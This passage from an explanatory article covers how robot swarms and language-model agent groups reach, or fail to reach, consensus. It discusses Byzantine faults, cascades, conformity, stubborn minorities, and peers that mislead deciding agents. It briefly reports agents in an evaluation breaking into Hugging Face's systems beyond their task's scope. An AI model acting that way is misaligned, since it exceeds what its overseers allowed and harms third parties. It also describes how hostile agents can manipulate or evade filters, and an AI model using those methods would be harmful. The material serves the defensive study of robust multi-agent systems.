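The links must also be spread in the right way. Suppose someone removes up to f members and divides the rest into two groups. However they do this, at least one group must contain a member that hears from f + 1 or more members of the other. (The full condition is slightly stricter because it allows for members who belong to neither group.)

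A network of two clusters can fail this test even if the robots within each cluster are tightly linked. Suppose each cluster has five robots, and every robot hears the other four in its cluster and one partner in the other cluster. The first cluster starts at 10, the second starts at 20, and f is 1. A robot in the first cluster receives four 10s and one 20. It drops the 20 and one of the 10s and stays at 10. The second cluster stays at 20 for the same reason. The clusters never agree, even though every robot is honest, because each robot discards the only report it gets from the other cluster. The network's connectivity is 5, which is enough for exact agreement with two hostile members if robots relay messages.

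Results of this kind are easy to get slightly wrong. Lamport and colleagues warned that they knew of no area of computer science or mathematics in which informal reasoning was more likely to lead to errors. Three decades later, LeBlanc and colleagues published their algorithm with a proof. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) reports that an attempt to check this proof by computer revealed imprecise logic in the main theorem and several missing steps, and it supplies a machine-checked proof.

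### When language-model agents have to agree

The theorems show that suitable procedures exist and assume that honest members follow them exactly. A language-model agent prompted only to reach agreement has no such procedure to follow.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested how well AI agents reach agreement. They gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on a single number. Agents had no reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification, read the others' proposals and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The outcome counted as valid only if all honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

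Only 41.6% of 600 runs without hostile agents reached valid consensus. (The paper also reports 25 runs per configuration, which would total 300 across the 12 combinations of model, group size and prompt it describes.) The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. In most failed runs, the agents ran out of time before agreeing, and few groups settled on a number that was not allowed.

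If every agent had simply adopted the lowest number proposed in the first round, all of them would have agreed after one exchange. The prompt instead told agents to look at what most others were proposing, and random starting numbers rarely contain a majority. In runs with no hostile agents, those using Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, reached valid consensus 75.4% of the time when the prompt did not mention hostile agents, but only 59.1% of the time when it warned that there might be some.

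Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to groups of eight honest ones. Even one hostile agent sharply reduced the success rate, again mostly by preventing agreement. The voting rule may have contributed. In a group of 12 with four hostile agents, stopping takes eight votes, so if the hostile agents vote to continue, a single honest agent that does the same can prolong the game. These hostile agents were weaker than the traitors in the theorems, because they had to send the same message to everyone. In practice, stalling is often less dangerous than agreeing on a corrupted value, since an operator can see that a group has stalled and step in.

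In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested whether trimming would help. They ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, using Meta's Llama-3.2-3B model, and varied the number of hostile agents. The condition n ≥ 3f + 1 then holds for up to seven hostile agents, so a suitable protocol could guarantee agreement in that range. The prompted agents often failed to agree in that range, and sometimes failed even with no hostile agents present.

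In the trimmed version, ordinary code removed the f highest and f lowest proposals before the agents read the rest. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed in smaller tests, with ten runs for each figure. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses words.

| Temperature | No hostile agents, untrimmed | Two hostile agents, untrimmed | Two hostile agents, trimmed | Four hostile agents, untrimmed | Four hostile agents, trimmed |
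|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

In the main comparison, which used 30 runs per setting, nearly all trimmed runs also reached agreement. Giving untrimmed groups more time did not help them agree. With six or nine hostile agents, none agreed in games of 20 or 30 rounds.

The improvement is large, but there were too few runs to show that trimming is reliable. At the 95% confidence level, ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and 30 in 30 with one as low as 89%.

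The hostile agents were also easy to filter out. Their prompts told them to push towards the top or bottom of the range, and trimming removes extreme values. The hostile agents did not know that the honest agents used a filter. Trimming kept working even with more than seven hostile agents, a number at which no protocol can guarantee agreement against every attack. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that hostile agents could evade the filter by proposing values within the honest agents' range.

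Dolev and colleagues' theorem covers such attacks only if members average the remaining values by a fixed formula. Anand and Pappas left that step to the language model, so the guarantee does not apply to their agents. An engineer who needs a group of agents to agree on a number can avoid this problem by having code do the averaging too, so that the agents supply only the starting estimates.

Trimming also helped when no hostile agents were present. With the filter dropping six values from each end, groups agreed in all ten runs, compared with six out of ten without it. The filter left each agent with at most three proposals from the middle of the range, so part of the benefit probably came from showing agents fewer conflicting numbers, whoever had proposed them.

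The two studies' success rates are not directly comparable, because Anand and Pappas did not require the final number to be one that an honest agent had started with. Both studies also used small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Model choice clearly matters, since Berdoz and colleagues' success rate was 15.8% with Qwen3-8B and 67.4% with Qwen3-14B, so neither study's results can be used to predict how often the strongest models of late 2026 would agree. Stronger models may still need explicit procedures, just as the GPT-6 Astra agents in Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment needed a reminder to check their shared store again.

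### Agreeing on an answer that is right

Agents usually have to agree on something more complicated than a number, such as a plan or an answer to a question. A filter can't sort such texts from lowest to highest and drop the extremes, so it has to compare them some other way. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) proposes a method for tasks with checkable answers. Each agent repeatedly judges how far to trust the answers it receives, filters them accordingly and refines its own answer.

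*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes a method in which worker agents produce answers at the same time and evaluator agents score them independently. Because the scores are numbers, code can combine them with a rule that limits the influence of hostile evaluators, such as dropping the highest and lowest scores before averaging. If four evaluators give an answer 7, 8, 8 and 0, dropping one 8 and the 0 gives it 7.5, while a plain average gives it 5.75. The method also doesn't rely on a leader to propose each answer. If it did, several hostile leaders in a row could force the group to start again each time, and every attempt would take more slow calls to a language model. Jo reports that the method significantly improved the quality of the chosen answers.

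Both methods are meant to improve the result as well as get all members to agree on it, but they depend on how well the honest agents can judge answers. In the theory, "honest" means only that a member follows the protocol. Lamport and colleagues similarly note that when computers read from a faulty sensor, a solution to the generals' problem ensures that they all use the same reading, but the reading may be meaningless.

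Errors that honest members share are especially hard to filter out because they look like consensus. If most evaluators run the same model and it overrates the same wrong answer, trimming is more likely to discard the one correct score than the wrong ones. Unanimous wrong answers like those of Kohli's panel would satisfy agreement, validity and liveness, since every member started with them.

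## How a group agrees on a wrong answer without an attacker

The nine models in Kohli's panel made many of the same mistakes before any of them saw another's answer. A group can also begin with enough evidence to find the right answer but miss it once members start listening to one another, even if every member is honest and reasons correctly.

### Information cascades

An information cascade begins when a member's decision no longer depends on its own private evidence, according to the definition in *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025). The standard example uses an urn. In a classroom version, which the blog The Noisy Channel (2010) quotes from a textbook, the urn holds either two blue marbles and one red or two red and one blue, with equal probability. One at a time, students draw a marble, look at it privately, put it back and announce a guess about which colour is in the majority.

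Suppose the urn is mostly red, but the first two students happen to draw blue:

1. The first student draws blue. A blue marble is twice as likely to come from a mostly blue urn, so the student guesses blue.
2. The second student also draws blue and guesses blue.
3. The third student draws red. The earlier guesses reveal two blue draws, so the odds are 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1, in favour of a mostly blue urn. The student guesses blue.
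4. The fourth student knows that the third would have guessed blue with either marble, so the third guess carries no information. The fourth student therefore faces the same odds as the third, and so does everyone who follows.

Every later student guesses blue, although about two-thirds of them draw red.

If the first two draws differ, they cancel out, assuming a student facing even odds guesses the colour of their own marble. The next two students then start afresh. Two students in a row both draw the majority colour with probability 4/9 and both draw the minority colour with probability 1/9, so four cascades in five are right, compared with 67% of guesses by a student alone. But a cascade starts after only 3.6 guesses on average, regardless of the group's size, and after that the group stops learning from its members' private information, as *Steering the Herd* (2025) points out. If 101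 students instead wrote down their draws and counted them, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) ran the experiment with people and paid them for correct guesses. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early draws made one possible. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) doubted that people were making the calculation above. In their experiment, the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained behaviour much better than that calculation did. People who follow this rule may guess less accurately, but their guesses reveal their evidence to everyone after them.

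Cascades and correlated errors can look identical once a group has agreed. To tell them apart, an operator has to collect members' answers before they communicate. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that when large models assessed applications in sequence, they agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. The paper attributes this to cascades, but similar models might have agreed nearly as often if each had judged alone. There is better evidence that agents influence one another in the paper's finding that later agents denied 23% more applications when one agent passed on a hedged remark such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" than when they received the same data in neutral wording.

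### Army ants that walk in circles

Army ants are nearly blind and find their way by following chemical trails, which they strengthen as they walk. If some ants lose contact with the main column and their trail closes into a loop, each ant keeps following those ahead, and the group can circle until the ants die of exhaustion.

This failure is hard to prevent because the ants' rule of following the strongest trail normally leads a stray ant back to the column. No ant in the circle is faulty, so a protocol that guards against Byzantine members would have no members to exclude. A higher quorum wouldn't help either, because the ants already agree.

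Unlike the students, the ants have little private evidence. They follow a trail that they renew themselves, so each lap strengthens the trail that leads them into the next. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) argues that social influence doesn't necessarily cause a cascade without such a feedback loop, in which the group's own behaviour becomes the signal its members respond to. Whether the group then corrects itself depends on how strong social influence is compared with independent judgement. Honeybee scouts keep some independence because they inspect a site themselves before dancing for it, even when another scout's dance led them there.

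### How a majority can hold a group in place

Language-model agents may follow a majority even when its choice tells them nothing new about the question. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups in which every agent ran the same model and supported one of two opinions. At each step, the program picked an agent at random, told it what all the others supported and asked which opinion it supported. Agents kept no memory of earlier steps. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent would choose the first opinion almost always fitted the formula

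P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The lead m is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own leaning.

For example, let β = 2 and h = 0.2. An agent that sees an even split chooses the first opinion 69% of the time, so a large group that starts evenly divided ends up supporting it almost unanimously. But if more than about 72% of the agents start with the second opinion, about 94% of the group ends up supporting the second. Each agent still leans towards the first opinion, but the majority it sees outweighs that preference. With h = 0.3, an agent that sees an even split chooses the first opinion 77% of the time, and the group settles on that opinion from any starting split.

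For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck, compared with 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. Groups of Gemma agents always came to favour renewable energy over fossil fuels. Between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, they chose self-identification when they started evenly split, but almost always settled on biological sex when 90% of them started with that view. Groups running Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model, did not get stuck on the gender pair.

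De Marzo and colleagues call a stuck group "misaligned", but these opinion pairs have no agreed right answer. The experiment tests whether a group can stay in a position it would not have reached from an even start. Its agents had no outside evidence that might have changed their opinions.

### Conventions that no agent chose

A group can also develop a preference that its members lack when tested alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in Science Advances in 2025), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see their own last five rounds, but the prompt didn't mention a wider group or any reward for group-wide agreement.

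Groups nevertheless settled on one letter with all four models tested, usually within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing among all 26 letters also reached agreement. Any letter would have served equally well, but some won much more often than others. With the full alphabet, groups always chose A because individual agents preferred it from the start. Groups also favoured particular letters even when their agents had no detectable initial preference.

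Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in games with only two letters, Q and M. Agents running Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third. By the third game, they responded differently to mirror-image histories. Agents that had failed to match with M and then Q next chose M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M next chose Q only 45% of the time. As more agents adopted M, their partners met it more often, and the small overall preference for M grew into a convention.

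The team also tested how firmly groups held their conventions by adding committed agents, which always used the other letter. The whole group switched once there were enough of them, and otherwise settled into a mixed state. Overturning a letter that groups tended to favour took more committed agents than overturning the other. The share needed ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, to 67%. Groups running Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the less favoured letter even without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25%.

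Although none of the letters is a wrong answer, a harmful bias could arise in the same way, and tests of a single agent's first choice would not detect it. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same research group, found that interaction can amplify a model's bias, create a new one or override the model's preference. The effect of group size was non-linear and depended on the model, so a test with ten agents may not predict what a hundred will do.

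Testing one agent can still be informative if the test includes messages from other agents. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) predicted how posts would spread through a network by measuring how a single agent responded to its contacts' behaviour. The measurement had to include the number of contacts, because an agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it, while one that saw 20 of 100 do so shared it far more often.

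### Premature consensus in discussions

Researchers can check whether discussion leads agents to wrong answers by using tasks with known answers. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave 7,300 tasks in areas such as finance, medicine, ethics and programming to groups of typically three, five or seven agents. In most of the non-programming tasks, agents first answered independently, then saw one another's answers, explanations and stated confidence. They could revise their answers over up to four more rounds.

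The groups failed 3,543 tasks, and 3,211 of those failures involved more than one round. The researchers found premature consensus in 1,913 (59.6%) of these multi-round failures, meaning that agents converged too early or followed the majority without checking the answer independently. A language model did most of the labelling. To check it, three people annotated each of 200 randomly chosen failures. They first described the errors without seeing the list of labels, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of the detailed labels. They then applied the labels themselves, and the automatic labels scored 0.84 against the final human ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed and false labels lower the score.

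These checks support the labels but don't establish that premature consensus caused the failures. In one comparison, it appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, but the labelling model's prompt assumed failure for the failed debates and didn't reveal the outcome of the successful ones. The researchers also labelled 304 debates without revealing any outcomes, pairing a correct and an incorrect debate on each question. They found premature consensus in 134 of these, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect debates. Premature consensus may therefore be common in debates generally and do harm mainly when the early majority is wrong.

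Comparing answers before and after discussion gives a more direct measure. The table gives percentages of all debates on each type of task, calculated from Pitre and colleagues' figures. It omits medical questions, on which agents often gave no definite answer at first.

| Task | Majority right at first | Group right at the end | Correct minority prevailed | Correct minority lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
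| Finance | 36.8% | 47.7% | 6.2% | 16.3% |
| Combining facts (HotpotQA) | 41.3% | 61.3% | 9.9% | 12.3% |
| Combining facts (MuSiQue) | 21.1% | 35.6% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
| General knowledge | 54.3% | 66.0% | 7.0% | 9.2% |
| Ethical judgements | 70.5% | 61.5% | 1.9% | 28.8% |

Accuracy rose on four of the five types of task and fell by 9 points on the fifth, ethical judgements. Part of the gain may come from agents that had given no answer at first. On every type of task, correct minorities lost more often than they won. Across all the tasks in this analysis, they lost 59% of the time in groups of three and 88% of the time in groups of seven. Part of that difference is expected, because a lone correct agent faces two others in a group of three but six in a group of seven.

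Stated confidence was a poor guide to whether a group had gone wrong. It rose by 10.5 points during debates that ended in a wrong answer and by 5.5 points during those that ended in a right one. In the final round, it averaged 89% when the group's answer was wrong and 93% when it was right.

### Newer models and the shape of the network

Groups need some conformity to agree, especially when members prefer different outcomes. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) had 36 agents choose between red and blue. If all of them chose the same colour within 50 rounds, agents assigned that colour as their preference earned £0.20 and the others earned £0.15. Otherwise, nobody earned anything. Each agent saw only its neighbours' choices.

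Six open models from 2024 reached consensus in 165 of 2,160 games (7.6%). OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6 Sol reached consensus in 129 of 180 (72%). These totals cover different conditions. The gap is wider under the conditions that both faced, where the open models reached consensus in only 2 of 1,080 games. People in similar experiments had reached consensus between 18% and 95% of the time, depending on the conditions.

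GPT-5.6 Sol agents seldom chose against the majority of their neighbours. Across all the models, games with more such choices were less likely to end in consensus. GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that the shape of the network also mattered.

| Network | Consensus without messages | Consensus with messages to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A few highly connected hubs | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Local clusters with many long-range links | 23 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
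| Nine tight groups of four, linked in a chain | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

In the tightly grouped network, an agent can match most of its neighbours while the next group holds the other colour. Each agent then follows its local majority, so the network stays divided. Messages helped because GPT-5.6 Sol agents used them to describe what was happening beyond the recipient's neighbours.

The game had no correct colour, so it measures how readily agents agree, not how well they choose. GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to go along with a majority helped it here but could be a weakness in a task where the first majority is wrong. The study included only one newer model, so its results can't show that newer models in general conform more.

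### A collective that nobody designed

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company, which was outside the scope of their task. By then they had formed a working group that nobody had planned. *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 joined the attack. Kevin Roose's New York Times column, reprinted in The Indian Express, reports that some agents assigned work to smaller teams. Some questioned whether the attack was ethical or within scope, but most of those that did went ahead anyway, and the objectors did not stop the rest. Roose suspects a kind of mob mentality. However, the agents were effectively copies of one another, so we can't tell from the numbers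 whether they joined because others had or because each would have acted that way alone.

### Do the remedies work?

Asking for private answers before discussion would completely solve the urn problem if the group then counted those answers. Pitre and colleagues' agents answered privately in the first round, but errors peaked in the second, when agents first saw one another's answers. Private answers therefore offer little protection if members can abandon them before the final decision. If the groups had voted on their first answers, they would have done 9 points better on ethical judgements but 11 to 20 points worse on the other tasks in the table. An operator has to test both procedures on questions with known answers to find out which suits the task.

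First answers can also help an operator decide which results to check. When a debate ended in agreement after the first round, the answer was right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer debates. The longer debates probably involved harder questions, so the gap doesn't mean that discussion made the answers worse.

Delaying commitment works if members gather evidence in the meantime. If the first 11 students at the urn had to announce the colour they drew instead of their best guess, the majority colour would be right 88% of the time, compared with 80% for an ordinary cascade. Aguirre and colleagues' robots similarly observed each area at least eight times before following a majority. Extra discussion is less useful. Pitre and colleagues found that it often preserved a wrong interpretation once agents had agreed on it.

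Protecting dissent can stop a cascade by revealing hidden evidence. Suppose that after two blue guesses, the teacher requires the third student to announce the colour actually drawn, and it is red. The odds in favour of blue fall from 4:1 to 2:1. If the fourth student also draws red, the odds are even, and that student can again go by their own marble. However, the student who has to report is right 67% of the time instead of 80%. The games with red and blue suggest that a group with many such members would also take longer to agree.

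Telling a language-model agent to play the sceptic protects a group less, because the instruction gives the agent no new evidence. Pitre and colleagues assigned roles, including sceptic and verifier, in some of their groups, but the roles had no detectable effect on how often groups failed. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures either. Groups with a supervisor switched back and forth between answers less often, but they failed about as often as groups without one.

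Access to evidence made the largest difference. When agents could retrieve relevant documents, their failure rate on the two sets of questions that require combining facts fell from 74.6% to 36.4%, and premature consensus became less common. Retrieval is an option only when the answer can be looked up, which may be why a correct minority is harder to protect on ethical questions.

Pitre and colleagues also trained a program to predict premature consensus one round before it began, using only the pattern of agents' answers and stated confidence. It caught 69% of cases, and 60% of its warnings were correct. A system could respond to a warning by checking the evidence before agents settle on an answer, but the researchers did not test whether such checks would improve the result.

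## How a minority can steer a swarm

A few members that never change their opinion can mislead a swarm even if all the others follow the rules. These stubborn members, also called zealots, keep advertising one option and ignore every message they receive. They may be hostile or just have broken receivers. They can prevent agreement or steer the swarm, which means changing the option that wins.

Reina, Zakir and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*, studied the first of these harms with 100 Kilobots choosing between two equally good options. Half of the stubborn robots favoured each option. Under copying, two stubborn robots on each side were enough to keep the other 96 undecided for most of an hour. Under cross-inhibition, the swarm kept a stable majority with 20 stubborn robots and wavered with 30. These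 balanced groups could stall the swarm but did not steer it towards either option, which requires an imbalance between them.

### The price of capturing a copying swarm

Suppose a share z of a very large swarm stubbornly supports option B, the worse of two, and advertises it as often as B's other supporters do. If a is the share that favours A, the remaining 1 − a − z favour B but can still change their minds. Under copying, A's share changes at the rate

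da/dt = q_a·a(1 − a − z) − q_b·a(1 − a)

The first term counts persuadable supporters of B who copy A. The second counts supporters of A who copy B, whether from a stubborn member or not. The two terms balance when

a = 1 − z·q_a/(q_a − q_b)

If the formula gives zero or less, A loses all its support. With qualities of 1 and 0.8, the formula becomes 1 − 5z. The swarm then splits evenly if stubborn members make up 10% of it, and A loses all its support if they make up 20%. Even 2%, or one robot in 50, keeps A's support from settling above 90%.

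The share of the swarm needed for a takeover is 1 − q_b/q_a, the relative gap in quality. With qualities of 1 and 0.95, that is only 5%, or one robot in a swarm of 20. An attacker therefore needs the fewest robots when the options are close in quality. A wrong choice also does the least harm in these cases by the swarm's own measure, but an attacker may care about something that the robots don't measure. For example, a thief may be waiting at one of two meeting places that the robots rate almost equally.

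The formula also overestimates how well a finite swarm resists a stubborn minority. If A ever loses its last supporter by chance, no robot is left for others to copy A from, while B can never disappear because its stubborn supporters don't switch. Given unlimited time, even one stubborn robot would bring the whole swarm to B, although in a large swarm this could take far longer than any real task.

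### Position in the network

The formula assumes that every member is equally likely to hear any other. *On the role of zealots in a best-of-n problem* (Njougouo, Tuci and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,000 agents in a network where most had few neighbours and a few hubs had many. The options had qualities of 1 and 0.9, for which the formula gives a takeover share of 10%. When the stubborn agents had the fewest neighbours, 150 of them reliably converted everyone else to the worse option. Fewer were needed when they occupied the hubs, because more agents heard each one.

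In a well-mixed version of the model, with copying slightly noisier than usual, adding 20% stubborn members cut support for the better option from 60% to 10%. Restoring the original support required raising that option's quality from 1 to about 2.1.

Njougouo and colleagues found that majority rule was much harder to steer. Even 150 stubborn agents with few neighbours did not change the outcome. But the simulations counted the stubborn agents as part of the half that initially favoured B, so adding more of them did not give B a larger start. If stubborn agents instead make up a share z of a well-mixed group and all the others begin evenly divided, A starts with (1 − z)/2 of the group and B with (1 + z)/2. After weighting by quality, B has the majority once z exceeds 5.3%. Majority rule can therefore take fewer attackers to capture than copying does, if they are there at the start.

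### Three kinds of interference with the same effect

An attacker doesn't need robots of its own. Zakir and colleagues show that altering messages, or placing misleading evidence where robots will find it, has the same average effect as adding stubborn members. Let η again be the fraction of updates that come from such interference instead of a neighbour's genuine opinion. If η_a and η_b are the fractions of the interference that favour each option, copying gives

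da/dt = (1 − η)(q_a − q_b)ab + η(η_a·b − η_b·a)

η is 0.1 when ten robots in a swarm of 100 are stubborn, when an attacker alters one message in ten, or when robots are designed to base one update in ten on the ground beneath them. In each case, the second term exerts a push that stays constant as the swarm's opinions change.

If all the interference favours B and the qualities are 1 and 0.8, this equation puts the takeover at about 17% instead of 20%. The threshold is lower because interference here arrives at the full rate for an option of quality 1, while stubborn members in the earlier formula advertise B at only 0.8 of that rate. Hostile robots could broadcast faster than either rate, and if each broadcast at twice the full rate, about 9% would be enough. Limiting how often any robot can broadcast would remove this advantage.

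The equivalence holds for averages over a large, well-mixed swarm. In a real arena, a stubborn robot mainly affects the robots near it, but someone who alters radio messages might affect robots anywhere.

Zakir and colleagues simulated 100 robots to measure how much interference each rule could withstand. When the worse option had 92% of the better one's quality, copying produced a stable majority only if interference made up no more than about 5% of updates. At 82%, the limit was about 10%. These limits applied even though the interference slightly favoured the better option. In another test with the 92% option, 5% interference split the robots evenly when about three-quarters of the interference favoured the worse option. The limits given earlier for cross-inhibition, about 17% and 40%, are much higher.

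More options make agreement harder. With up to five options and unbiased interference, swarms that used copying became much less cohesive even when interference was below 10%, while swarms that used cross-inhibition changed little with interference up to about 15%.

In the 24 trials with physical robots, the only interference came from the colour of the floor. The study's evidence on stubborn robots and altered messages therefore comes from equations and simulations.

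### What cross-inhibition costs

A swarm can form a clear majority for the wrong option. Cross-inhibition typically fails this way, by settling firmly on the worse option, and Zakir and colleagues compare this failure to sending a message to the wrong address. Copying typically fails by deadlock, which they compare to a denial-of-service attack that makes a system unresponsive.

Adding stubborn supporters of B to the equations for cross-inhibition gives

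da/dt = a[q_a·u − q_b(b + z)]
db/dt = q_b·u(b + z) − q_a·ab

where b is the share of persuadable supporters of B and u is the undecided share. With r = q_b/q_a, a majority for A can survive only if z is below

[(√(1 + r + r²) − r)/(1 + r)]²

The table compares this limit with the results for copying.

| Quality of B, if A's is 1 | Stubborn share that evenly splits a copying swarm | Share that captures a copying swarm | Share that overturns an established majority for A under cross-inhibition |
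|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 0.95 | 2.5% | 5% | 14% |

Once a swarm has settled on the better option, cross-inhibition protects close decisions much better than copying does, but it gives less protection when the options differ greatly. Cross-inhibition is also vulnerable at the start. If the options have qualities of 1 and 0.95 and everyone else is evenly divided, about 2% stubborn members are enough to send a very large swarm to the worse option. Under copying, the same 2% would leave the better option with 60% support. An attacker facing cross-inhibition therefore gains most by acting early, and the swarm is then hard to win back.

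### Why some interference helps

Stubborn members can make cross-inhibition more accurate, as can a moderate amount of independent exploration. Suppose a swarm has settled on the worse option, but each option has some stubborn supporters. Those who support the better option keep making other members undecided, and they recruit undecided members more often because they advertise a better option. If there are enough of them, the majority for the worse option can't last.

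In Reina and colleagues' equations, with qualities of 1 and 0.8, this point comes when about 23% of members are stubborn, half of them on each side. The swarm then moves to the better option from any starting point, and about 79% of all members, counting the stubborn ones, end up supporting it. Zakir and colleagues argue that this effect differs from ordinary noise because the bad choice stops being stable, whereas noise might help a swarm escape it by luck.

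The interference has this benefit only if it doesn't lean too far towards the worse option. If all the interference comes from an attacker pushing the worse option, the stable majority for the better option disappears, as in the table. Designers can get the benefit more safely by having robots sometimes check the options themselves, provided the better option isn't much harder to find.

### Misleading peers among language-model agents

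In Ashery and colleagues' naming games, committed minorities overturned conventions that were neither right nor wrong. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) used questions with known answers. One agent read answers and short justifications from five peers, then gave the final answer. This measures how one member responds to misleading messages, though it is not fully a collective decision because a single agent decides.

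The misleading peers all argued for the same wrong answer, and their prompts allowed them to invent authorities. The other peers tried to answer correctly. The table shows how often the deciding agent was right when every agent ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The exam questions had ten options each. The other questions came from a test of social bias and described situations involving two people. In the clear situations, the text contained the answer, while in the unclear ones the correct answer was that nobody could tell.

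| Misleading peers out of five | Science, engineering and mathematics exams | Unclear situations, gender | Clear situations, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 97.4% | 93.5% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 97.8% | 93.0% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 96.3% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 82.7% | 65.9% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 38.3% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 16.7% | 38.8% |

Consulting honest peers helped GPT-4o most on the exams, where it scored 46.8% on its own. With three misleading peers, it scored lower than it did alone on all three sets of questions. A plain majority vote among the peers would have scored even lower, because three votes for the same wrong answer always win.

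Some models were easier to mislead. On a test of whether a request needed an outside tool, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, fell from 57% with honest peers to 9% with three misleading ones, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Reasoning before answering gave only partial protection. With five misleading GPT-4o peers, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini answered 72% of questions about race correctly when the situation was clear, compared with 52% for GPT-4o. When the situation was unclear, it answered only 28% correctly, compared with 24% for GPT-4o.

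Ko and colleagues also varied the peers' apparent expertise by changing the model behind them. The deciding agent wasn't told which model each peer ran, so it had to infer expertise from the text. When Qwen2.5 7B faced three misleading peers running the same model, it answered 29.9% of the exam questions correctly across all subjects. That fell to 22.6% when the peers ran the larger Qwen2.5 14B. On the tool test, the same change reduced its accuracy from 46% to 28%. The larger model may have written better arguments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of apparent expertise from the effect of more persuasive content.

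The effect of rhetoric depended on the model reading it. The researchers told three misleading peers to stress their credentials, argue logically or appeal to emotion. None of these styles made the peers better at misleading Qwen2.5 7B, and some made them worse. With Qwen2.5 14B, claims of expertise and logical arguments lowered accuracy in every group of exam subjects. All three styles also lowered accuracy in unclear situations, by up to 7 percentage points, but none did so in clear ones.

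When a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy in clear situations about gender fell from 81% to 72%, but its accuracy on the exams hardly changed.

These results probably overstate how readily agents abandon what they know. The prompt told the deciding agent to base its answer on the other agents' responses and not to explain its reasoning, so some of the conformity was the agent following instructions. The models were also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the study did not test whether newer models conform less.

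### Where the comparison with robots fails

A copying robot follows a fixed rule, so its designer can calculate how many stubborn members it takes to capture the swarm. Language-model agents have no fixed rule. In unclear situations, one misleading peer out of five had no harmful effect on GPT-4o's accuracy, although copying a peer at random would have reduced it from 97% to about 78%. Accuracy collapsed only when the number of misleading peers rose from three to four. In clear situations, the largest drop came when the number rose from two to three. The threshold depends on the model, the task and the prompt, so an operator has to measure it.

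Arguments also differ in content, whereas one robot's "blue" is the same as any other's. In one case that Ko and colleagues describe, four peers gave the right answer, but the deciding agent sided with one misleading peer that ran a larger model. In another, two emotional arguments prevailed over three correct ones. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often a minority wins this way. A correct minority can also win by supplying evidence that others can check, which a robot broadcasting only a colour cannot do.

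Finally, the deciding agent read its peers' messages only once, and no other agent read its answer. In a swarm, each converted member converts others, which is how 5% can convert the rest. Language-model agents that repeatedly read one another's answers could amplify a small minority in the same way, but an experiment with one reader and one round can't measure this.

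## How hostile updates corrupt a shared model

A hostile client in federated learning can propose any change to every parameter of the shared model, whereas a stubborn robot can only repeat the option it supports. The client therefore has more ways to do harm, and some of them leave the model looking normal.

### What attackers want

The crudest attacks aim to stop training. A client can do this by sending huge or random updates to an unprotected server, and a broken client can do it by accident. A subtler attacker lets training finish but makes the model less accurate, so that a keyboard, for example, gives everyone worse suggestions.

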